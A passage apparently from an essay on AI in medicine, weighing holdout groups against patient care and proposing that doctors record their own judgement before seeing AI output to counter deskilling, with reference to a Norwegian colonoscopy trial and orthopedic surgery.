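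A hospital would find a holdout group harder to justify. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI than without it, so they might have missed more polyps in a permanent group of patients examined without AI. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons, like pilots, deliberately maintain their ability to work without AI and that hospitals assess it periodically. Hospitals could do this without giving any patient worse care by having doctors record their own judgement before looking at the AI's. That would take more of the doctors' time, and it would work only for decisions that can wait a few minutes.
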